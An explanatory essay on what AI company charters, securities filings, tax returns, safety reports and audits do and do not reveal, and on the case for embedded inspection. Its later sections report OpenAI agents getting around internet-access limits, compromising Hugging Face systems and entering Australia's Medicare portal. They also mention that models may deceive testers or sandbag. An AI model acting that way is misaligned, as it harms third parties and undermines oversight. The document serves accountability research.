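# Public documents and AI company accountability: what independent readers can and cannot establish

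## What AI companies put on the public record, and how binding each document is

The handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems includes OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Most of them have told the public that they exist to do more than make money. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared their legal structures for the AI Now Institute, a research group. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise in much the same words to benefit humanity, but their legal structures differ. Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation, OpenAI has moved from nonprofit to hybrid to public benefit corporation, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust attached. Lévesque concludes that all of them end up settling conflicts in favour of financial interest.

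Outsiders who want to test either the promises or the verdict have to work mostly from documents. These include state corporate filings, nonprofit tax returns, securities filings from publicly traded companies, agreements with state attorneys general, court papers, and the safety policies, model reports and blog posts that companies publish themselves. Lying in some of these documents is a crime, but a company can rewrite others at any time without notifying anyone.

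### The certificate of incorporation

A US corporation is formed by filing a founding document with a state. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, calls this the certificate of incorporation, though many people call it the charter. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the certificate must give the company's name, purpose and classes of shares. Whoever signs it affirms, under penalty of perjury, that the facts in it are true. The state permanently keeps the certificate and every amendment as public records, so replaced versions remain on file.

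A public record may be neither free nor online. The Delaware Code sets a fee of $10 for the first page of a plain copy and $2 for each page after that, so a 25-page certificate costs $58. A certified copy, which courts accept as initial proof of what the certificate contains, costs $50 plus $2 a page. The same provision overrides Delaware's freedom-of-information law and says the state does not have to release its records in bulk, so a reader has to request them for a specific company. The Delaware Division of Corporations' request form, the *Certification Sheet*, has an option for "All Charter Documents", and the Division asks for a cover memo with the requester's name and address. Britain, where DeepMind files its accounts, puts company records online for free.

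Ordering a company's certificate of incorporation costs little, but few people seem to have done it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, ordered Anthropic's certificate and its past versions in June 2024, described them in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, and put the files in a shared online folder. Later writers have relied on that one order. Lévesque cites the folder as the source for Anthropic's mission, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) used it to trace how the mission had changed.

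Anthropic's 2021 certificate committed the company to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison found that every later version up to 2024 has "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead. The newer clause drops the list of kinds of improvement and adds a time horizon. A director could perhaps use it to justify giving up a benefit today for safety in twenty years, which the 2021 wording supports less clearly. But both versions are so broad that it is hard to think of a decision that would satisfy one and breach the other. The file shows the wording and roughly when it changed, but it contains no reasons for the change, so a reader can only guess whether it reflects a turn towards safety, a retreat from specifics or something else.

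The penalty for perjury has little effect on a purpose clause like this one, because a company that neglects its stated aim has hardly made a false statement. The certificate also omits much that a reader would want to know, including who owns the shares.

### Why a charter outranks a blog post, and what it can leave to private papers

State law overrides a company's certificate of incorporation, which in turn overrides its bylaws, the internal rules on matters such as meetings and elections. The Delaware Code allows bylaws to contain anything "not inconsistent with law or with the certificate of incorporation". Policies and public statements rank below the bylaws, since management or the board can usually just decide to drop them. In a company with stockholders, the board must normally propose any change to the certificate, the stockholders must vote for it, and the company must file the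 amendment where outsiders can find it.

A company that acts against its certificate can also be accused of acting *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, a charge that could not be based on a blog post. Opponents of OpenAI's 2024 plan to free its business from nonprofit control made this argument in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. They told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that removing that control would contradict the certificate and so exceed the company's powers.

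The certificate does not always settle the matter, though, because Delaware lets most of its provisions depend on "facts ascertainable outside such instrument", provided that the certificate explains clearly how those facts affect them. Such a fact can be a decision by any person or body, including the company.

Anthropic's certificate shows how much can depend on private documents. The company had disclosed that large enough majorities of stockholders could, without the trustees' consent, change its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of trustees that elects most of its board. The certificate that Stein-Perlman obtained gave the percentages. But one route required a majority of certain shares "held by the Founders (as defined in the Voting Agreement)", and that agreement, a contract among stockholders about how they will vote, was private. The agreement that set up the trust was also private.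 Stein-Perlman could not work out who was able to meet the thresholds, and concluded that the trust agreement still held "crucial answers".

The public usually cannot read a company's bylaws either, because companies do not ordinarily file them with the state. Delaware does not require it, and the West Virginia Secretary of State's *Certified Copies of Records* page directs people who want bylaws to the company. An investors' rights agreement, which can give large investors regular information and sometimes a veto over major decisions, is a contract that also stays private unless another law requires its disclosure.

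### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a Delaware corporate form for profit-making companies with a declared social purpose. Under the Delaware Code, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. The law does not rank these or give any of them a minimum weight.

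Anthropic has described this duty in two ways. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post on its website, has Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance the interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its sale of shares to the public, has "required to balance". The statute uses "shall", so the securities filing is the accurate one. Still, the post's looser verb is not far from how the duty would probably work in practice, because the law protects directors at nearly every point:

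- Directors meet the standard if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".
- They owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit.
- If they have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the certificate provides otherwise. Since a certificate may also excuse directors from paying damages for other kinds of breach, a stockholder who won might get a court order and no money from the directors.

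Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, however badly the company's conduct affects other people. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. For a company worth $1 trillion, they would need $20 billion of stock if it is private and $2 million if it is listed. Anthropic had applied for a Nasdaq listing by October 2026, and the lower threshold would apply once it is listed.

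At least every two years, a Delaware public benefit corporation must give its stockholders a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure them and its success in meeting them. Outsiders have no right to see this statement. The corporation has to publish it, or measure itself against a third party's standard, only if its own certificate or bylaws require it. Experts told the Associated Press, for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

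### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

A company can also give up the status, as xAI did. Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of the form. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups* quoted the state filing, which gave the company's general purpose as having a "material positive impact on society and the environment" overall. That wording closely follows the definition of "general public benefit" in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter, and every benefit corporation in the state must have that purpose.

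A Nevada company gives up benefit corporation status by amending its articles of incorporation (the state's name for the charter) to remove the statement that it is one. At least two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares must approve the change, including shares that normally carry no vote. The filing is the only public notice the company must give.

xAI ended its status in May 2024, and for more than a year hardly anyone outside seems to have noticed. In May 2025 Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation. In July the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in the background material for its ratings. The news came out that August, when CNBC reported it from the records of Nevada's secretary of state. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp'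 In Nevada* summarised the report, including its suggestion that even Toberoff appeared not to know.

The amendment is about as good as document evidence gets for the change of status, since it is what ends the status. What the change meant is less certain. MediaPost linked it to a new approach to the environment, because a month later xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis. That timing does not show that the change led to the turbines. It is also unclear whether the old status would have stopped them, since Nevada requires directors to consider the environment and the community but generally not to put them first. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026.

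### Tax returns and agreements with attorneys general

Most US charities must file Form 990, an annual return, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and an officer signs it under penalty of perjury. It lists the organisation's mission, income, spending, grants, board members, highest salaries and related companies. A charity must show its recent returns to anyone who asks, and the IRS and several private websites post them free. Readers can compare returns across years to find changes in wording, as they have with OpenAI's descriptions of its mission.

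The form can appear most of a year or more after the events it covers, and it describes the nonprofit but shows little of what happens inside a company that the nonprofit controls. The public versions of most charities' returns also omit donors' names. Anthropic was never a nonprofit and, as Willison notes, does not have to make these yearly public filings.

A charity has no stockholders who could sue over its purpose, and state law gives much of the job of enforcing that purpose to the attorney general. Attorneys general often prefer a negotiated agreement to a lawsuit. OpenAI reached such agreements with Delaware and California in 2025, when it reorganised its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced in Delaware News (2025) that OpenAI had accepted a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". That quotation comes from a press release, and readers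 need the text of the agreement to know what OpenAI is obliged to do. The attorney general can sue if the company breaks its undertakings or misled the state to get the agreement, but members of the public generally cannot. They may also never learn what the two sides discussed but left out.

### Securities filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anyone can read it free on the SEC's website. The SEC's staff review it and ask questions, but they do not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

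Companies keep such filings truthful mainly because they could be sued over them. Investors who bought the shares can recover losses if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a fact that made it misleading, and they do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Deliberate lies can bring criminal charges. More people are financially liable for the accuracy of an S-1 than for that of any other document discussed here, which is a good reason to prefer it to a blog post when the two conflict.

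That liability covers statements of fact that matter to investors. A company does not take on a duty to follow its stated values by including them in a prospectus. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus, but the Associated Press noted in its report on Anthropic that the words were not legally binding.

The exhibits are often more useful than the main text, because companies must attach their important contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's S-1. They included five charter and bylaw documents, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and the trust and founder agreements. Stein-Perlman could not get documents of this kind from Delaware in 2024, but they became free to download under a law meant to protect investors.

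Even so, SEC rules let a company black out contract terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material. Rijo found that Anthropic's contracts were missing prices and the revenue targets that unlock some of Google's funding. The company also partly controls the timing of disclosure. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement, and outsiders first saw the registration statement on 26 October. A private company that never offers shares to the public does not have to file one.

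### Court records

Lawsuits can reveal material that no disclosure rule covers, such as internal emails, board minutes and testimony about private meetings. US federal courts keep their filings on PACER, an online system that charges ten cents a page, and volunteers repost many of them for free on CourtListener. State courts have their own systems, some of which are much harder to search.

Court records exist only if someone with the right to sue does so, and how far readers can rely on them depends on the type of document. A complaint contains one side's allegations, usually unsworn, though a judge can penalise lawyers who file claims without reasonable grounds. A deposition (testimony taken before trial) is sworn, and lying in one is perjury. An internal email filed as an exhibit may be genuine and still mislead, because one of the parties chose it out of thousands. Judges also seal trade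 secrets, and a case that settles early may leave most of the evidence unseen.

### Safety frameworks, system cards, commitments and posts

The documents that deal most directly with dangerous AI have mostly been the least legally binding. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A system card is a report released with a particular model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Companies normally post both on their websites for free. For years they did so voluntarily, and in most places they still do. Since January 2026, however, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

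For a system card, the company usually selects the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests on the released model, but they cannot easily test unreleased earlier versions or read the full logs. A framework's key terms, such as "severe", "adequate" and "where appropriate", often leave the decisive judgement to the company that wrote it.

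Voluntary commitments are promises that companies make alongside governments. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House on a list of commitments about testing and security. Sixteen companies accepted another list at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The governments published both texts, but neither sets a penalty for breaking a promise or requires a company to report its progress to an outside inspector.

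Blog posts and interviews are the least binding. A company can edit or delete a post at any time, so a careful reader saves a dated copy. Still, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements that misled them. Both routes work best against specific factual claims, such as "We tested this model for X before release," which are either true or false. Courts tend to treat general claims like "we put safety first" as talk that no reasonable person would rely on.

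### Wording, duty and conduct

Someone citing one of these documents may be making a claim about its wording, the duty it creates, or what the company did, and each claim needs its own evidence. Readers can check the wording of Anthropic's purpose clause in the certificate itself. The duty comes from the Delaware statute, which requires directors to weigh that purpose along with other interests and lets only stockholders sue. Whether Anthropic develops AI for humanity's long-term benefit depends on what it builds, releases and holds back, and the certificate is not evidence of that.

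A company's public statements, legal duties and conduct can differ completely, as they did at xAI by May 2025. Musk's lawyer was calling the company a public benefit corporation, though its legal duties as one had ended a year before. To learn about its conduct, in this case its use of turbines, someone had to look at what it was doing in Memphis.

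## The case for close reading of public documents

These documents reveal little about conduct on their own, so anyone who spends months reading them should be able to justify the effort. That justification has come mainly from three sources. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ordered Anthropic's certificate from Delaware, has read companies' filings, policies and test reports for AI Lab Watch. Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to adopt stronger safety policies. Academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly rating of how much the developers of large general-purpose models disclose.

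They all practise close reading, which means comparing the exact wording of documents with each other, with earlier versions and with what the company did. Put together, their writings make an argument with five premises:

1. AI companies ask the public to trust them on the strength of commitments they have stated.
2. The texts of those commitments, and of the reports that go with them, are the part that anyone can check.
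3. A reader does not need the company's permission or money, and does not have to sign a confidentiality agreement.
4. Other people can repeat the reading and correct it.
5. The reading produces a dated record that regulators, courts and journalists can use.

Outsiders should read these documents closely and publish what they find, even though they will never see much of what matters.

### Why the companies' own words matter

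Johnston announced the Midas Project in June 2024 and attributed part of the risk from AI to a market failure. Companies are racing one another, and customers who want them to slow down have no good way to show it through what they buy. Johnston thought regulation was the most promising remedy but was coming too slowly, which left companies to choose their own safety measures.

A company in that position is asking people to believe it. Anthropic introduced its trust as something that "helps to align our corporate governance with our mission", and developers release new models based on their own test results. Johnston's description of a voluntary system has been partly out of date since SB 53 took effect, but the law gives people more reason to read safety frameworks closely, because their wording now helps determine what a company must do.

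The first premise fails for a company that promises nothing. Midas's first target was Cognition, a startup that makes the coding agent Devin. Midas could not find any published safety policy from Cognition, so it had no text to compare with the company's conduct and could only ask for a policy.

### Checking a conclusion against the evidence printed beside it

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, applied the method to the safety test results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish with their models. Stein-Perlman compared the companies' conclusions that various models lacked certain dangerous capabilities with the results meant to support them.

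For its model o3, OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It described the first as close to saturated, meaning that models were scoring too high for the test to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that o3 could not yet give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon. It did not explain how the scores supported that conclusion or what score would have led to a different one.

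Comparing two of Anthropic's reports revealed an omission. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that it no longer considered a biology test called LAB-Bench a valid way to rule out danger. In its later report on Claude 4, it wrote that its models scored below the threshold on that test but did not mention its earlier judgment.

Stein-Perlman also used results from outside the companies. In Anthropic's tests on a set of AI research tasks, Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already obtained a score of 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman assumed that METR had done a better job of drawing out what the model could do, but allowed that Anthropic might have had a good reason for the difference and not explained it.

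These models are long out of date, but the method also applies to newer ones. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reduces a similar approach to asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

A mismatch shows that the company has not made its case in public, but not that the model is dangerous. In one of Stein-Perlman's examples, Meta had concluded from low scores on some hacking tests that its model was not a threat. Other researchers reran the tests with better methods, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities anyway, so Meta had reached a correct conclusion by bad reasoning. Stein-Perlman also called some of the examples "cherry-picked", because the companies had not published enough for a systematic analysis.

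### Permission, repetition and correction

Midas emailed Cognition to ask about its safety policies and got no reply, but Midas could still run its campaign. An inspector who needs access to a company's systems cannot proceed if the company refuses.

Outsiders do get more information when companies cooperate. For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, researchers scored ten companies on public information. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies released new information relevant to an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the 2024 improvement in scores to these disclosures. For the 2025 edition, the researchers had to gather the information on six of the thirteen companies themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably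 higher, so a score depends partly on how much effort the company put into answering.

Reading also takes a lot of work. The 2025 edition took the team a year. AI agents helped find documents, but the researchers checked every item by hand. A reader's independence from the companies also may not last. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, started a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this and says that the team had finalised the scores beforehand and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

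Other readers can check the index because it defines each indicator, explains what would satisfy it and gives an example of a good enough disclosure. Companies can also dispute their scores. Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score on AI Lab Watch from 45 to 48 after an Anthropic employee sent in corrections.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with STREAM, a checklist of what a developer should report about a test. It argues that developers sometimes have to rush chemical and biological tests before a release, and that a wider group of experts could suggest improvements if developers published more detail.

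Repeated reading is better for catching misreadings than for settling what a result means. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post agreed that Anthropic should explain its reasoning but thought its high thresholds were defensible. The commenter argued that the tests of the time did not require the long memory and continual learning that real tasks do, so a high score was weak evidence of real danger. Rereading the report would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about how test scores relate to real danger.

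### A dated record

The Midas Project built an online platform that monitors changes to AI companies' safety policies. The transparency index can also reveal changes, since it covers many of the same companies each year. In 2024 the developer AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it had used to train its model (6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations) and how much electricity (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours). In 2025 it gave no such figures. A reader who looked only at the 2025 disclosures would not have known that the company had published such figures before.

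Journalists and politicians have made some use of such records. Fortune (2025) reported on *The OpenAI Files*, a long compilation of concerns about the company by the watchdogs Midas and the Tech Oversight Project. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that British lawmakers questioned Google's delay in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, given the company's public commitments. They could do so because the commitments and the release both had dates.

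Wan and colleagues also write that the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress incorporated the 2023 index. This is the index team's own account of its influence, and it concerns the design of new rules. Lawmakers can borrow a list of disclosure topics without acting on what the index found about any particular company.

The argument depends most on the second of the five premises, that the texts contain what people need to know. If they don't, it hardly matters that reading takes few resources, can be repeated and is well dated. The premise is true of the texts that companies publish, and Stein-Perlman's work on test reports shows that reading them can be very useful. But the clause that decides who controls a company may be in a contract that nobody outside has seen, and the most worrying test result may be one that the company left out. A reader then has to decide what, if anything,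 to conclude from what is missing.

### Why silence can be bad news

In 2024, Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic was probably withholding its trust agreement because the terms were weak. This is an inference from silence, since it draws a conclusion about the terms from the company's choice not to publish them.

Economists have a theory of when such inferences work. Milgrom (2008) introduces it in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* with the example of an investor who is thinking of buying shares in a new public offering. The company's officers show the investor an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of their technology. The investor has to wonder what they decided not to show.

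Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic result, which economists call unravelling, in 1981. Suppose ten companies have governance terms that the public would rate from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), with one company at each rating. Each company can publish its terms or withhold them, but cannot lie about them.

If all the companies keep quiet, the public assumes that each is average, at 5.5. The companies rated 6 to 10 would look better than that by publishing, so they do. The average of the silent companies is now 3, so the companies at 4 and 5 publish too. The average falls to 2 and the company at 3 publishes, then to 1.5 and the company at 2 publishes. Only the worst company is still silent, and the public can infer its rating from its silence.

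In practice, a lot of information stays private. In *Silence is Safest* (2018), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng call the unravelling argument compelling but point out that firms, defendants and politicians often keep quiet even though they know it looks suspicious. The argument assumes that publishing is free, that the audience knows the company has something to publish, that everyone agrees on what counts as good news, and that the audience is suspicious enough of silence. Each assumption can fail for an AI company.

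### Why a company with good news might also keep quiet

A company may have nothing to publish. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One of Dye's explanations is that outsiders cannot be sure the managers have the information.

Adding ten more companies to the example shows how this stops the unravelling. They have the same spread of quality but no evidence of it to publish, so they have to stay silent. The public can't distinguish them from companies that are withholding evidence, and its estimate of a silent company settles at about 4.6. Companies with evidence that puts them at 5 or above publish it, while the four at 1 to 4 do better by staying silent along with the ten that have no evidence.

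Freedman and Hadfield (2026), writing in Fortune about hacking failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, point out that the public knows about them only because the companies chose to disclose them. No independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. If another company has announced no safety incidents, it may have had none, failed to notice one or covered one up, and outside readers can't tell which.

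Publishing may carry risks. Lawyers may advise against releasing a contract because someone could use its wording in a lawsuit, and a detailed account of security measures could help an attacker. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about meeting their 2023 commitments. Eleven of them got zero for protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Some of the eleven may have had poor security, while others may have had good security that they did not want to describe. The paper recommends that companies making public commitments also disclose how they are meeting them, in a form others can verify. That is reasonable, but until they do, a zero measures what a company has disclosed, not how safe its weights are.

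A company can also be silent in public while telling a government a great deal. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. The organisation thinks this alone cannot produce trust and accountability. Even if that is right, the trend makes public silence weaker evidence that a company is hiding something from everyone.

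**The audience may disagree about what is good.** Bond and Zeng suggest that a company may stay silent because it does not know what its audience wants and prefers a safe outcome to a gamble. In their model, companies with middling information disclose it, while companies with information at either extreme stay silent because it would delight one kind of audience and appal another. They cite research that found that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings, and that the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings do not display them.

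An AI company could be in a similar position with its governance terms. Terms that give trustees great power over the business might reassure people worried about safety but deter investors, and weak terms might do the reverse. A company that doesn't disclose its terms could therefore have unusually strong ones or unusually weak ones. This explanation is less convincing when the main investors have already seen the terms in private, because withholding them from the public wouldn't reassure those investors.

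An audience may be too trusting of silence and underestimate how bad the withheld news is. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. Players tended to reveal good news and withhold bad news. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what had been withheld.

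Most people get no such feedback about AI companies, so a watchdog can be useful just by pointing out what is missing. An article at VoxEU, which publishes economists' research for general readers, similarly recommends that policymakers help consumers "understand the sound of silence".

### Putting numbers on it

How much a reader should infer from a company's silence about its terms depends on how often companies with strong terms stay silent compared with companies with weak terms. Suppose 200 companies have agreements, half with strong terms and half with weak ones. If companies publish strong terms 80% of the time and weak terms 10% of the time, 20 companies with strong terms and 90 with weak terms stay silent. About 82% of the silent companies (90 of 110) then have weak terms, so a reader who started out undecided has good reason to suspect that a silent company's terms are weak.

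Now suppose that lawyers usually advise against publishing such agreements, and companies publish even strong terms only 30% of the time. As before, 90 of the companies with weak terms are silent, but now 70 of those with strong terms are silent too. Of the 160 silent companies, 90 have weak terms, which is about 56%, or barely more than half.

The reader's initial estimate also matters. The table gives the chance that a silent company has weak terms, assuming throughout that companies with weak terms publish them 10% of the time.

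| Chance of weak terms before the silence | If companies publish strong terms 80% of the time | If companies publish strong terms 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 24% |
| 50% | 82% | 56% |
| 80% | 95% | 84% |

A reader who already distrusts a company will find its silence damning in either column, but nearly all of the 84% in the bottom right-hand cell comes from that prior distrust. If companies published strong terms only 10% of the time, the same rate as for weak terms, silence would not change the odds.

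### What a reader needs to know before using the inference

People who argue from a company's silence usually explain why it would hide something embarrassing. That explanation holds whether or not the company has anything embarrassing to hide, so it isn't enough. They also need to show that the company would probably have published if it had nothing embarrassing to hide. This is harder because it requires knowing something about the company's other reasons for secrecy.

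Readers can judge what a company could disclose partly by what its competitors disclose. Wan and colleagues report that, in the first edition of the transparency index, 82 of the 100 indicators were each satisfied by at least one of the ten companies. A company that says it cannot publish something a competitor has published should have to explain how its situation differs. However, none of the thirteen companies in the 2025 edition adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. When no company discloses something, readers learn very little about how the companies compare on it.

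When a company leaves information out of a document, its own earlier documents are often better evidence of why than other companies' documents, because its lawyers, competitors and investors probably change little from year to year. A general policy of secrecy does not explain why a company stopped publishing a figure, though a new model or a new legal threat might. It also helps to know whether anyone has asked for the information, since a company that ignored a direct question has at least had the chance to consider answering it.

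The strength of silence as evidence also depends on what the reader is trying to infer from it. The Midas Project's fruitless search and unanswered email were fairly good evidence that Cognition, a startup less than a year old, had no finished safety policy. They were much weaker evidence about whether its engineers were testing Devin for dangerous behaviour, which they could have been doing without a written policy. The Midas Project wrote that it didn't know whether Cognition was assessing the risks.

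## The case for inspection from inside the company

A visitor who could read Cognition's test records and talk to its engineers would probably have found out within a day whether the company was checking Devin for dangerous behaviour. Many AI researchers think outsiders need that sort of access, because a company decides what to test, record and publish, so even a careful reading of its documents cannot verify what it did. These researchers want audits, in which outsiders examine a company's non-public systems or records, or talk to its staff.

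### Why published information falls short

The argument for AI audits drew on other industries. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared thirteen kinds of audit in the United States, including those of company accounts, clinical trials and nursing homes. In every one, the auditor had some way to get confidential information. Nursing home inspectors, for example, visit the building, read clinical records and interview people. Researchers who studied AI products from outside had no such rights, and some faced legal threats for their research. A group at New York University received a cease-and-desist order while studying how Facebook's algorithm delivered advertisements.

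*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied the argument to the models themselves. Someone with black-box access can send a model questions and read its answers, as a customer can, but cannot examine its inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit because it shows how the actual system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper does not settle when auditors need deeper access.

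AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). The paper predicts that public information will become less adequate as AI improves. Companies may use their most dangerous systems only in-house, and may withhold details that would help criminals or hostile states. As systems become more complicated, their outputs will reveal less about how they work, and more capable models may deceive their testers or deliberately do badly on a test.

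These reasons apply even if the company is honest, which makes the argument stronger than a general complaint about corporate secrecy. Brundage and colleagues also worry about motives. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead.

### Following a test result into the company

Stein-Perlman could tell from OpenAI's report on o3 that the biology scores did not support the conclusion. An auditor inside OpenAI could also have asked for the model's full answers, the grading and any runs the company left out. These could help show whether a low score came from a lack of ability, a refusal to answer or a fault in the testers' software. Transcripts could also help explain why METR got a much higher score from Claude Sonnet 3.6 than Anthropic did.

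The auditor could then test versions of the model that the public never sees. Outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. By then a model may already have caused harm. During internal testing, for example, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

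Agent logs, incident reports and monitoring alerts can show what the company does between public reports, including whether anyone follows the published safety policy on an ordinary day. Staff could explain what these records leave out, such as why they chose a threshold or whether anyone reads the alerts. An auditor could then check their answers against the logs, which a journalist with an inside source usually can't do.

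Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, use the term "embedded assessment" for an arrangement in which evaluators get access similar to an employee's and typically work in the company's offices. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Readers could not have learned of them from Anthropic's documents, however honest those were, because Anthropic did not know about them either.

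Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

Inspection still requires a lot of trust in the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and put the best existing practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

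### When the Medicare breach became known

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The dates come from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) arranges these messages in chronological order.

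| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
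| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Australian media report the prime minister's announcement |

*OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 June. The two dates are consistent because the breach happened before dawn in Australia, when it was still the previous day in California. Albanese made the breach public in a speech to the United Nations (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or personal information.

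OpenAI notified the government 83 days after the breach, and the public heard about it after 97 days. For much of that time no document could have revealed the breach, because OpenAI's security team seems not to have known about it. The team documented it after looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By 12 August a record existed, but only inside OpenAI, which took at least another 29 days to send its email.

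An embedded evaluator might not have done much better at first, because in June and July the evaluator would have had to notice something that OpenAI's staff had missed. Such work can be hard even after an incident is known. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much to analyse that they delegated much of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

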